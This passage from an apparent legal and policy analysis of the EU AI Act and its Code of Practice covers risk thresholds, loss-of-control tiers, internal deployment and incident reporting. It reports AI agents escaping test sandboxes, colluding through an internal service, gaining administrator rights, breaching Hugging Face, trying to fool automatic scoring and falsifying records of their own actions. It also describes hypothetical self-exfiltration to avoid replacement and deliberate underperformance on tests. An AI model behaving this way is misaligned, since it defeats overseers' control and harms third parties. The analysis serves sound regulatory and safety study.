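The threshold covers computation used before release. According to the Act's preamble, this includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work into stages. But it leaves out the computation used when people run the model. Many models now give better answers when they reason for longer, and a customer can run hundreds of copies on the same problem. Both can make a model more dangerous without adding to the computation that counts toward the threshold.

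The Code partly makes up for this once a model is in the category. Signatories must consider how much computing power will be available to users, and an increase large enough to change what the model can do is a reason to update their risk assessment. Neither rule applies to a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations unless the Commission has designated it.

The threshold also covers more models every year. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting warned that hundreds of models could pass it within a few years, in a statement published with the final text and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts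 and governments had urged it to. According to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold. The figure was still 10^25 when the AI Omnibus entered into force in July 2026.

The chairs wanted the Commission to use its powers to limit the duties to the most advanced models. A small company that builds a fairly ordinary model shouldn't need the same risk management as OpenAI, and the AI Office can't examine hundreds of models closely.

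But if the threshold is raised, the provider of a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus might no longer have a duty to manage that risk, even though the model can still do so after better models overtake it. The chairs also suggested exploring thresholds based on capabilities. A test of a model's knowledge of viruses would handle this example better than a count of operations, although someone would have to keep the test up to date and make sure that it measured the model's full ability.

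### What the Code asks providers to look for

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, after nine months of drafting with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. Signatories of the safety and security chapter must always assess four "specified" risks. Three come from what people might do with a model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

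The fourth risk is loss of control, which the Code describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication, the pursuit of power and a model's own work on creating better AI as possible causes. Like the Act's other rules for models, this one applies however the model is used, so it covers the model inside the agent on the office servers.

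The Code separates a model's capabilities from its "propensities", meaning what it tends to do. A model may know how to disable a monitoring program and never try. Signatories must consider both when they look for sources of risk. The propensities include:

- not acting as people intended, or disregarding human values such as fundamental rights
- using its abilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive
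- resisting changes to its goals, or seeking power
- colluding with other AI models, or coming into conflict with them
- acting without reasonable regard for the law
- discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and a tendency to make things up

The Code's glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, such as a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately doing badly. This is much closer to the problem of a model misleading its developer than the Act's ban on manipulation is. It also deals with the problem before release, when the developer can still act on it.

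Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers. This standard is familiar in product safety, but here even the best available technique may be poor. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest this, because Anthropic is one of the companies that have published most about the problem. The Code also requires providers to leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A company that can't tell whether its model is deceiving its testers should therefore be more cautious about releasing it, although the company decides how much more.

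### One model from training to release

Suppose the developer of the office agent's model has signed the Code and is training a successor with 5 × 10^25 operations. The developer hasn't yet set its own limits for loss of control, so it borrows those in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's public summary of how it applies the Code, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026).

The developer first needs a framework document describing how it will manage risk across all its models. It must complete this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the new model, and at least two weeks before release. The framework sets out levels of risk, called tiers, and what the developer will do when a model reaches each one. The developer must also estimate when a future model will reach the next tier.

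To identify a model's risks, the developer starts with the four specified risks, which are included automatically, then looks for others using incidents with similar models and information from the AI Office. It writes scenarios for each risk. In one, an agent that maintains a company's servers learns that the company plans to replace it and copies itself to a rented computer abroad.

**Analysing them.** The developer's staff build a simulated office network and give the model the same tools the agent will have, because the Code requires tests to match expected use. They ask the model to do routine maintenance and leave a message about its replacement where the model will find it. They run the test many times with variations, since a model that recognises one setting as artificial may not recognise another. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent outside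 evaluators must normally test the model too. If the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified, it can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

The developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The Code accepts a percentage or a word such as "moderate", which is probably the more honest choice for an event that has never happened.

**Deciding whether the risks are acceptable.** Under OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a model in the first tier is worse than an expert at complex tasks and deceives people only in narrow situations that testers set up. A model in the second tier does the work of an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection across several kinds of test. A model in the third tier surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control.

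Suppose the new model manages long software projects as well as an expert does. It tried to hide a mistake in 3 of 200 runs, and the testers noticed each time. This result doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two tiers, and the developer can't know how many hidden mistakes the testers missed. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. The developer does the same and puts its model in the second tier.

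The developer decides that the risk is too high for general release. To reduce it, the developer limits the model to customers it has vetted, monitors the model's written reasoning and blocks it from installing software without a person's approval. The Code also requires the developer to protect the model from theft, at least by attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must guard against insiders too, including both disgruntled employees and the model itself, so it runs the model in a closed environment from which the model can't easily copy its own files. The developer then repeats the assessment with these measures in place.

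If the developer now judges the risk acceptable, it sends the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. The report can come up to 15 working days later if the Office has an interim version and agrees that the developer is acting in good faith. The report explains why the developer went ahead and what would change its mind. It includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from the outside evaluators.

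The developer does not need the AI Office's permission to release the model. The provider of the Dublin recruitment software likewise carries out its own conformity assessment. But the AI Office receives the model report without asking for it, while a market surveillance authority usually sees a technical file only on request.

After release, the developer must monitor how people use the model, report serious incidents and, for its most capable models, normally update the report every six months. If the Paris company connects the office agent to its customers' bank accounts, the developer may have to update the report earlier, because new tools can change what the model can do. The need for an earlier update does not depend on whether the agent's intended purpose has changed.

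Someone inside the company must be responsible for meeting these obligations. Large signatories can show compliance by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. Otherwise, the person responsible for warning about a model might have a bonus that depends on its launch. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets these rules and provides a checklist, partly based on practice in other safety-critical industries.

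### Did the Code put catastrophe before rights?

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination on its main list of systemic risks, along with loss of control and weapons. By the third draft, in March 2025, the main list had shrunk to the current four risks. Discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights were on a second list of risks that companies could consider.

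Rights groups objected that companies would have to prepare for disasters that might never happen but could treat existing harms as optional. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe was a prominent critic. (Uuk reports that in November 2026 she became one of two elected co-chairs of the Advisory Forum, which advises on how to apply the Act.) Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process. Several members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that the draft rewrote what they had agreed, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights alongside public safety.

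The chairs answered by pointing to another part of the same definition, which covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities. In their final statement, they call this the core of the definition. Bias in recruitment often won't meet that condition because simple models show it too, whereas only a very capable model could evade its developer's control for long. The Code also cites the "international approaches" in Recital 110 as a basis for its list of four risks.

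The first argument is a reasonable reading of the law, but it doesn't exclude every form of discrimination. If thousands of employers use agents built on the same advanced model, and the agents share a bias too subtle for simpler models to have learned, the harm could meet the definition. The second argument is weaker because Recital 110 also mentions bias and discrimination.

The final Code moved some way towards the critics. It gives risks to fundamental rights as one of five types that signatories must use to look for systemic risks. Its examples include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, and sexual images of people without their consent, and the text says that signatories "will draw upon" the examples. The four specified risks still have a stronger position:

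| Step in the Code | Four specified risks | Discrimination, privacy and other rights harms |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the risk | Always | Always, as part of the search for other risks |
| Treat it as a systemic risk of the model | Always | Only if the provider concludes that it meets the definition |
| Test the model for it | Always in a full assessment | Only if the provider has identified it as systemic |
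| Set measurable tiers | Always | Provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |

OpenAI's framework suggests that the difference matters. Its public version covers the four specified risks and has no separate category for discrimination or privacy, although its manipulation category mentions the undermining of democratic processes. OpenAI may have considered these harms and concluded they were not systemic, but the public can't see its reasons.

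Companies still have to obey the GDPR and equality law, and the high-risk rules will cover recruitment software from December 2027. No comparable law deals specifically with loss of control, so it is fair for the Code to give it special attention. But that doesn't justify leaving rights harms to each company's judgement, because testing a model for bias costs little compared with training it.

The dispute also complicates the idea that data-protection thinking kept dangers such as loss of control out of the Act. This chapter gives loss of control priority over privacy. A signatory can conclude that privacy is not a systemic risk of its model, but it must still consider loss of control.

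### Limits that providers set themselves

The Code requires providers to define measurable risk tiers for each specified risk, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Each provider decides for itself where the tiers begin and what risk is acceptable, whereas legislators set the limits in the Seveso rules for chemical plants.

CSET sees an advantage in requiring companies to set limits in advance, even if they choose those limits themselves. A company that has promised not to release a model in a certain tier can't quietly change its mind the week before a launch. According to CSET, hardly any companies had defined acceptable risk before the Code, so they could decide case by case under commercial pressure. Signatories can still update their frameworks, which reduces the advantage, but they must record how and why they did so, and the AI Office receives every version in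 full.

The Code leaves providers room to set their own thresholds for systemic risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, includes in its definition a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. No regulator calculated these figures for the Code. Another provider could choose 500 deaths and argue that its approach was also appropriate, though the AI Office could disagree.

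OpenAI's framework also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires them. OpenAI, one of the largest signatories, calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns, which depend on how many people use the model and for what. The version that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may contain more detail, but the public version does not yet meet the Code's requirement.

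The tiers for loss of control have a more basic problem. OpenAI's third tier begins where monitoring can no longer reliably detect that a model is evading control, but the company needs some form of monitoring or testing to know that a model has reached that tier. It would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a model's growing success at fooling testers who know what to look for. OpenAI says that most of these tiers may change substantially.

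Outsiders can check little of this. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. In November 2026, three non-profit groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. As Uuk reports, they want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about training computation and test results.

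### Who has signed?

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. Several small firms have since left the list and others have joined. In September 2026 the European Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI, the developer of Grok, had signed only the safety and security chapter.

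Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The list of signatories also had no Chinese companies, although Chinese developers make many of the most capable models that anyone can download.

Signing the Code brings a practical benefit. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (July 2025), the European Commission promised to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", which goes too far, because the Act gives that presumption only to companies that follow harmonised standards, and none exists yet for these models. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still conclude that they have broken the law.

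Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties under Articles 53 and 55. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, the AI Office now expects them to have found another way to cover the matters in the Code's three chapters (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If he is right, the Code is becoming the standard the AI Office applies to all providers, and those that refuse to sign mainly have to do more work to prove the same things.

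A company that has not signed could accept that Article 55 requires it to assess systemic risks but deny that it needs outside evaluators, tiers or a report every six months, since the article mentions none of these. The AI Office would then have to show that the company's own method was inadequate. Meta has until August 2027 to comply for Llama 3.1 because it released the model before August 2025.

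## Does the Act cover models used only inside the company that built them?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. One of the two OpenAI models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product. The other, which according to OpenAI had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident", was a research model that only a few of its staff used and that it never intended to release. The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a company making the model available in the EU, so it is uncertain whether any applied to the research model.

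### The July break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents that were stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

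| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | During training, a team at OpenAI notices an agent using an internal software service as a message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm during a security test, but the staff on duty advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the software service. OpenAI finds that agents have gained administrator rights, closes the gaps it knows of and resumes testing |
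| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet through another weakness |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19–21 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server units that handle Hugging Face's datasets, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts at other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the earlier alarms, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led it to respond sooner.

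OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information on how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

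These findings are limited because OpenAI set the period that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. METR writes that the report leaves out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

Even so, the case combines autonomy, deception and loss of control. The agents pursued a goal for days without anyone directing them, falsified records, and acted outside OpenAI's control until somebody noticed. OpenAI could still shut them down at that point.

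Other companies had similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered companies' systems during testing, according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

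Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable under the Act, which would be true only if the Act covered at least one of the models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports on the consequences in Brussels.

### Why product law starts with a sale

A prototype kettle that never leaves the workshop can hurt only the people who work there, and workplace-safety law already protects them. Its designers may change it every day, so officially checking each version would be wasted effort. Once the kettle goes on sale, the authorities have a finished product and a date by which it must be safe, and inspectors can find it in shops.

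EU product law gave legislators a precedent for regulating things that companies make for themselves. Under EU machinery law, a factory that builds a metal press for its own use has a manufacturer's duties, because the press can crush a worker's hand whether or not the factory sells it.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that laws on advanced AI have inherited three assumptions from product regulation: that development ends before use begins, that the risks come from external users, and that duties should start when a product enters the market. Internal deployment, in which a company uses a model only within its own organisation, doesn't fit any of them. The model may do valuable work for months while its developers are still changing it. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023.

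Developers also tend to restrict models less inside the company than outside it. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other models, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. The July agents had fewer safeguards than the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers use, and OpenAI found that its commercial safeguards would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

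An unreleased model can also affect later products. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Suppose an internal model writes the safety tests for its successor and leaves out those the successor would fail. The developer would then release the successor based on those tests, and a regulator that began its work at release would be reviewing evidence the earlier model had already made unreliable.

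Outsiders have little chance of noticing such a problem, because a model that stays inside the company has no customers to complain about it and no independent researchers to test it. In July, Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems and disclosed it three days before the alarm that led OpenAI to its agents. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the public might never have heard about the attack. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

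### What the Act says about release and research

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying it "for distribution or use" on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free download therefore counts, and so does a trial for ten selected customers.

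The Act's duties for AI systems can also begin when a system is put into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. If the furniture manufacturer in Hamburg developed its own recruitment software and never sold it, it would still have a provider's duties, like the factory with its press. But for general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a), which sets out which providers the Act covers, mentions only placing on the market.

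The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". The word "before" is hard to apply to a model that its developer never plans to release. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion lasts as long as the model stays inside the company. The AI Office could answer that "before" implies a later release, so the exclusion doesn't cover a model that will never be released. The first reading is closer to ordinary English, but it would free a company from the Act's duties for models it considers too dangerous to sell.

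Article 2 contains two further exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used only for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so the accidental escape in the July test probably doesn't count as real-world testing.

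Recital 97, in the preamble, deals with internal use most directly. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. But the duties for models should not apply if the provider uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk, however, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

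The last of these sentences looks like an exception to the one before it. If so, a company could use a small model to sort its own invoices without any duties under the Act, but it would have duties if it used a model as capable as the one in the July incident.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models similarly include, among their examples of placing on the market, a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Writing code for a commercial chatbot might well be essential to the chatbot. Taking part in a hacking test is less clearly essential, though a company that uses such tests to help sell a model would find it hard to argue that they are irrelevant to its business.

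### Four ways to cover internal use

In Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, Matteo Pistillo examines whether these provisions can fit together. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version. Apollo is a research organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Pistillo regards the question as open, but he finds four arguments in Article 2(1) for covering an internal AI system:

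| Words in Article 2(1) | Pistillo's argument | OpenAI's research model in July |
|---|---|---|
| Providers "putting into service" AI systems | A company that lets its staff in the EU use an internal system has supplied it for its own use | Covered if staff in the EU used it in their work, but probably not if they were only testing it |
| Providers "placing on the market" AI systems | Use in the company's own business can be use "in the course of a commercial activity" | Covered on a broad reading of "market", again if the use was in the EU |
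| Deployers located in the EU | An EU office that uses an internal system is a deployer | Covered only if an EU office used it |
| Output "used in the Union" | A system that runs abroad is covered if staff in the EU use what it produces | Covered if researchers in the EU used its results; an attack on a server in the EU probably wouldn't count, because the preamble refers to output intended for use there |

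The argument from own use is the most convincing, because "own use" is in the definition. The argument from placing on the market needs support from outside the Act. Pistillo draws on the EU's 2023 law against products linked to deforestation, which counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, and on the Commission's handbook on product rules, which describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. But if a company placed a system on the market simply by using it, the Act would hardly need a separate rule for own use.

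All four arguments depend on some connection with the EU. OpenAI has offices in Dublin and Paris, but describes the users of the research model only as "a small number of OpenAI personnel". If they all worked in San Francisco, and nobody in Europe used the results, all four arguments would fail.

A bigger difficulty is that these arguments only bring an AI *system* under the Act, which imposes few duties on a system unless its use is on the high-risk list, falls under a transparency rule or is banned. Solving hacking exercises falls into none of these categories. Even if Pistillo is right on all four points, the Act would have required almost nothing of OpenAI in July on that basis alone. The duties to evaluate a model, reduce its systemic risks and secure it belong to the rules on general-purpose models, so the important question is whether covering the system also covers the model inside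 it.

### Does the model count as well?

Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting a model into service. Pistillo considers the objection that legislators left those words out deliberately, so a company has no duties for a model it does not release. He answers with Recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market once the company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. A company that wants useful work from a model has to build such a system, because the model can do little until it is connected to computers, code and other tools.

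The European Commission supports part of this argument in its answer about agents. It writes that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. The July agents had tools, shared messages and acted on other computers, so they were almost certainly AI systems with a model inside.

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover an internal system built on a narrow model, such as one that only predicts staff turnover, but not an internal system built on a much more capable general-purpose model.

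The weak point is that Recital 97 is not binding. When Pistillo rejects a reading of Recital 109 that would widen the research exemption, he points out that a recital can't override the articles of a law. A company could use the same rule against him. The best reply is that Recital 97 doesn't contradict the articles, because Article 3(10) defines making available as supply for distribution *or use*. A court could accept this, but that would stretch the word "market" to cover a model that never leaves the company.

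Kwon and Casper also think that Recital 97 would bring most general-purpose models used internally under the Act, although they note that the boundaries remain untested. Andrš (2026) took up the question in September in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, after OpenAI revealed the research model's role. She argues that companies can't assume the Act exempts models they never release to the public. She considers this especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help, because much of that work would happen inside the developer.

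Her "may" is about as strong a claim as the law supports. The argument is stronger for the kind of model she has in mind, one that does research for its developer every day, than for the July agents, which were being tested.

### Research and testing

The scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) would protect OpenAI only if science were the research model's sole purpose. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly because Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the resulting system is in service.

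To draw the line, he turns to REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH treats experiments as scientific research if they take place under controlled conditions and use less than one tonne of a substance a year. It treats product development separately. He takes two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose. A model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, to study it safely, would pass both tests, but a model that helps make the company's next product cheaper to train would fail the test of purpose.

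He acknowledges that scale is a poor guide to whether research is scientific, since CERN's particle accelerator is enormous. Purpose can also be unclear, because a discovery made out of curiosity may improve a product a year later.

Pistillo also notes that the GDPR treats research differently. Its preamble says scientific research should be understood broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court applied that understanding to the AI Act, an AI company could describe much of its internal work as science. An idea from data-protection law could then help to leave a powerful model outside the Act, but only if judges preferred the GDPR's preamble to the AI Act's own distinction between science and product development, which seems unlikely.

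OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It values the same abilities in its commercial models, so it would have trouble showing that the research had no connection with products.

The exemption for testing in Article 2(8) is a better defence. Pistillo thinks that it ends when a company first puts a model to use, inside or outside the company. It is unclear whether OpenAI had reached that point with the July model. Its staff were still testing the model if they were studying it, but they had already put it into service if it was helping them with other research. Kwon and Casper observe that the change from testing to use may have no clear date. A team might start by checking whether a model can fix errors in code, find that it can, and gradually stop fixing them by hand.

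### Unreleased models and early versions

The answer may also depend on how a model relates to products already on sale. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, the long and expensive first stage in which it learns from a huge body of data. Anything the developer does to the model after that, before or after release, is part of the same model's life.

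GPT-5.6 Sol is the easiest case. Because OpenAI sells it, the company has to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, even when it runs the model in a test with the safeguards off. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in July but still did damage. One ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset to a public page.

A third model appeared on 19 July, in a separate test that did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents found a digital key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not plan to release this model either, but it came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next product. OpenAI said the two were distinct models with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

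If they shared a pre-training run, as this suggests, they would count as versions of one model under the guidelines. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the AI Office could ask how the company dealt with the July events when it assessed Astra's risks. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have broken the law in July. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, but Article 3(63) leaves out models still in research before release.

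The research model that led the attack is the hardest case. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost certainly puts it above the threshold for systemic risk. If it came from the same pre-training run as a model on sale, the guidelines would probably cover it as another version of that model. If OpenAI trained it separately, the only remaining argument that the Act covers it is the one from Recital 97.

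A company could therefore have different duties for two equally dangerous models because of which pre-training run each came from, which outsiders usually can't check. The gap in coverage may be smaller in practice than it looks, because pre-training a leading model is so expensive that companies have good reason to base their internal models and their products on the same run.

### What the Code asks for before release

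The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, not just at release. They carry out lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as when a model gets more computing power or new tools. They may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and two days later it resumed the security tests. If the Code applied to the research model, this rule required OpenAI to have good grounds for thinking that the risk was acceptable. It had closed the known gaps, which counts in its favour. But its incident responders didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another, so they were mistaken about what risk they faced.

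The case also shows that the testing the Code requires can itself be dangerous. Providers must test the full extent of a model's abilities, and for hacking this often means switching off the safeguards that customers get. These tests become more dangerous as models become more capable. OpenAI responded by promising stronger isolation for its research systems and closer monitoring of its agents' written reasoning.

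The AI Office learns much less about a model that stays inside the company. Signatories must give it a detailed report on a model only when they place that model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for purely internal models, the Office mainly receives the company's general framework for managing risk and reports of serious incidents. It would therefore learn very little about what happened between the company writing that framework and an incident occurring.

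Officials can learn some things about unreleased models indirectly, from the reports on released ones. In each report, the company must describe how it uses the released model to develop, supervise or test other models, and outline how it plans to improve that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. An attentive official could notice that the company uses an unreleased model for much of its research and ask about it.

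Signatories also have considerable freedom in deciding when to reassess a model. They must update a model's report if they have reason to believe that a change has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. If a company gives an internal model slightly more access every week, each step may seem too small to matter. After six months, the model could have enough access to change the company's most important systems without anyone having reassessed it.

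The Code can't settle whether the Act covers purely internal models, because the Code applies only to models that the Act covers. The Commission's powers are also limited to those models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It could decide on its own to use those powers against a purely internal model, but the company could then ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision on the ground that the Act doesn't cover the model.

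Legislators could remove the doubt with a short amendment to Article 2(1)(a) covering putting a general-purpose model into service as well as placing it on the market. California's law on advanced AI already mentions internal use. Kwon and Casper warn that a broad rule could burden harmless experiments and that a narrow one would be easy to avoid. Limiting the change to models with systemic risk would reduce the burden, because few companies train such models and most of those companies already have duties for the ones they sell.

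### Military and national-security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether or not they are released. The preamble justifies this exclusion by the member states' responsibility for their own security and by international law's role in governing warfare.

The exclusion applies whatever type of organisation is involved, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when a government made telephone companies hand over customers' data to its security services. Without this wording in the AI Act, a company working for an intelligence agency might likewise have had to follow the Act even though the agency did not.

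The word "exclusively" sets the main limit. The Act covers image-analysis software that a company sells to both an army and a fire service. If the police start using a system that an army developed for itself, they must make sure it meets the Act's requirements for that use.

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. A developer that sells a model to the public therefore keeps its duties for that model even if a defence ministry is also a customer. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company builds for a ministry alone. The company would be supplying it commercially, which suggests that the Act applies, but the ministry's government could rely on another part of Article 2(3), which says the Act must not affect the member states' powers over national security.

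Such a model is easy to imagine after July 2026. Agents that can break into a well-defended company within days would interest intelligence services, and a government might prefer to keep them secret. If the government successfully argued that Article 2(3) exempted the agents, the AI Office could not ask how the intelligence service tested them or what would happen if they got out.

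## Can the AI Office find out about incidents and act on them?

The AI Office depends heavily on AI companies to tell it about incidents. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. In July 2025 only the EU and China had a reporting duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

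### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

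DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of these terms are vague or undefined in the Act. For example, the Act sets no amount above which damage to property becomes serious.

A bigger problem is that the definition of a serious incident requires harm. Suppose the developer of the office agent's model tests how well the model can hack, and staff discover that it did badly on purpose. Nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, so on a literal reading this doesn't count as a serious incident. Yet the developer has learned that it can't trust its test results, which a safety regulator would want to know. If the developer released the model anyway and the model later shut down a hospital's network, the duty to report would begin only then.

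The third item on the list is broader than the others because the GDPR protects a fundamental right. So an agent that copied strangers' medical records without permission might cause a serious incident even if nobody misused the records. A company might have to report that agent but not the model that hid its hacking ability.

Data-protection thinking is not to blame for this gap, however. Under the GDPR, a company that loses a laptop full of medical records must normally tell the authority within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It can't wait to see whether a thief uses the records. EU law on medical devices also covers near misses. If a nurse stops a faulty pump just before it gives a patient ten times the right dose, the manufacturer may have to report the fault.

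The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act followed the medical-device rule and covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to harm, but the negotiators removed those words. The legislators therefore chose a narrower duty than they could have taken from either of the traditions the Act drew on.

Article 73 sets a parallel reporting duty for high-risk systems, using the same definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the duty's first aim as an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. This can work for a product with thousands of users, because a report about one injured patient may protect the next. It works less well for loss of control, where the first harmful case could also be the worst.

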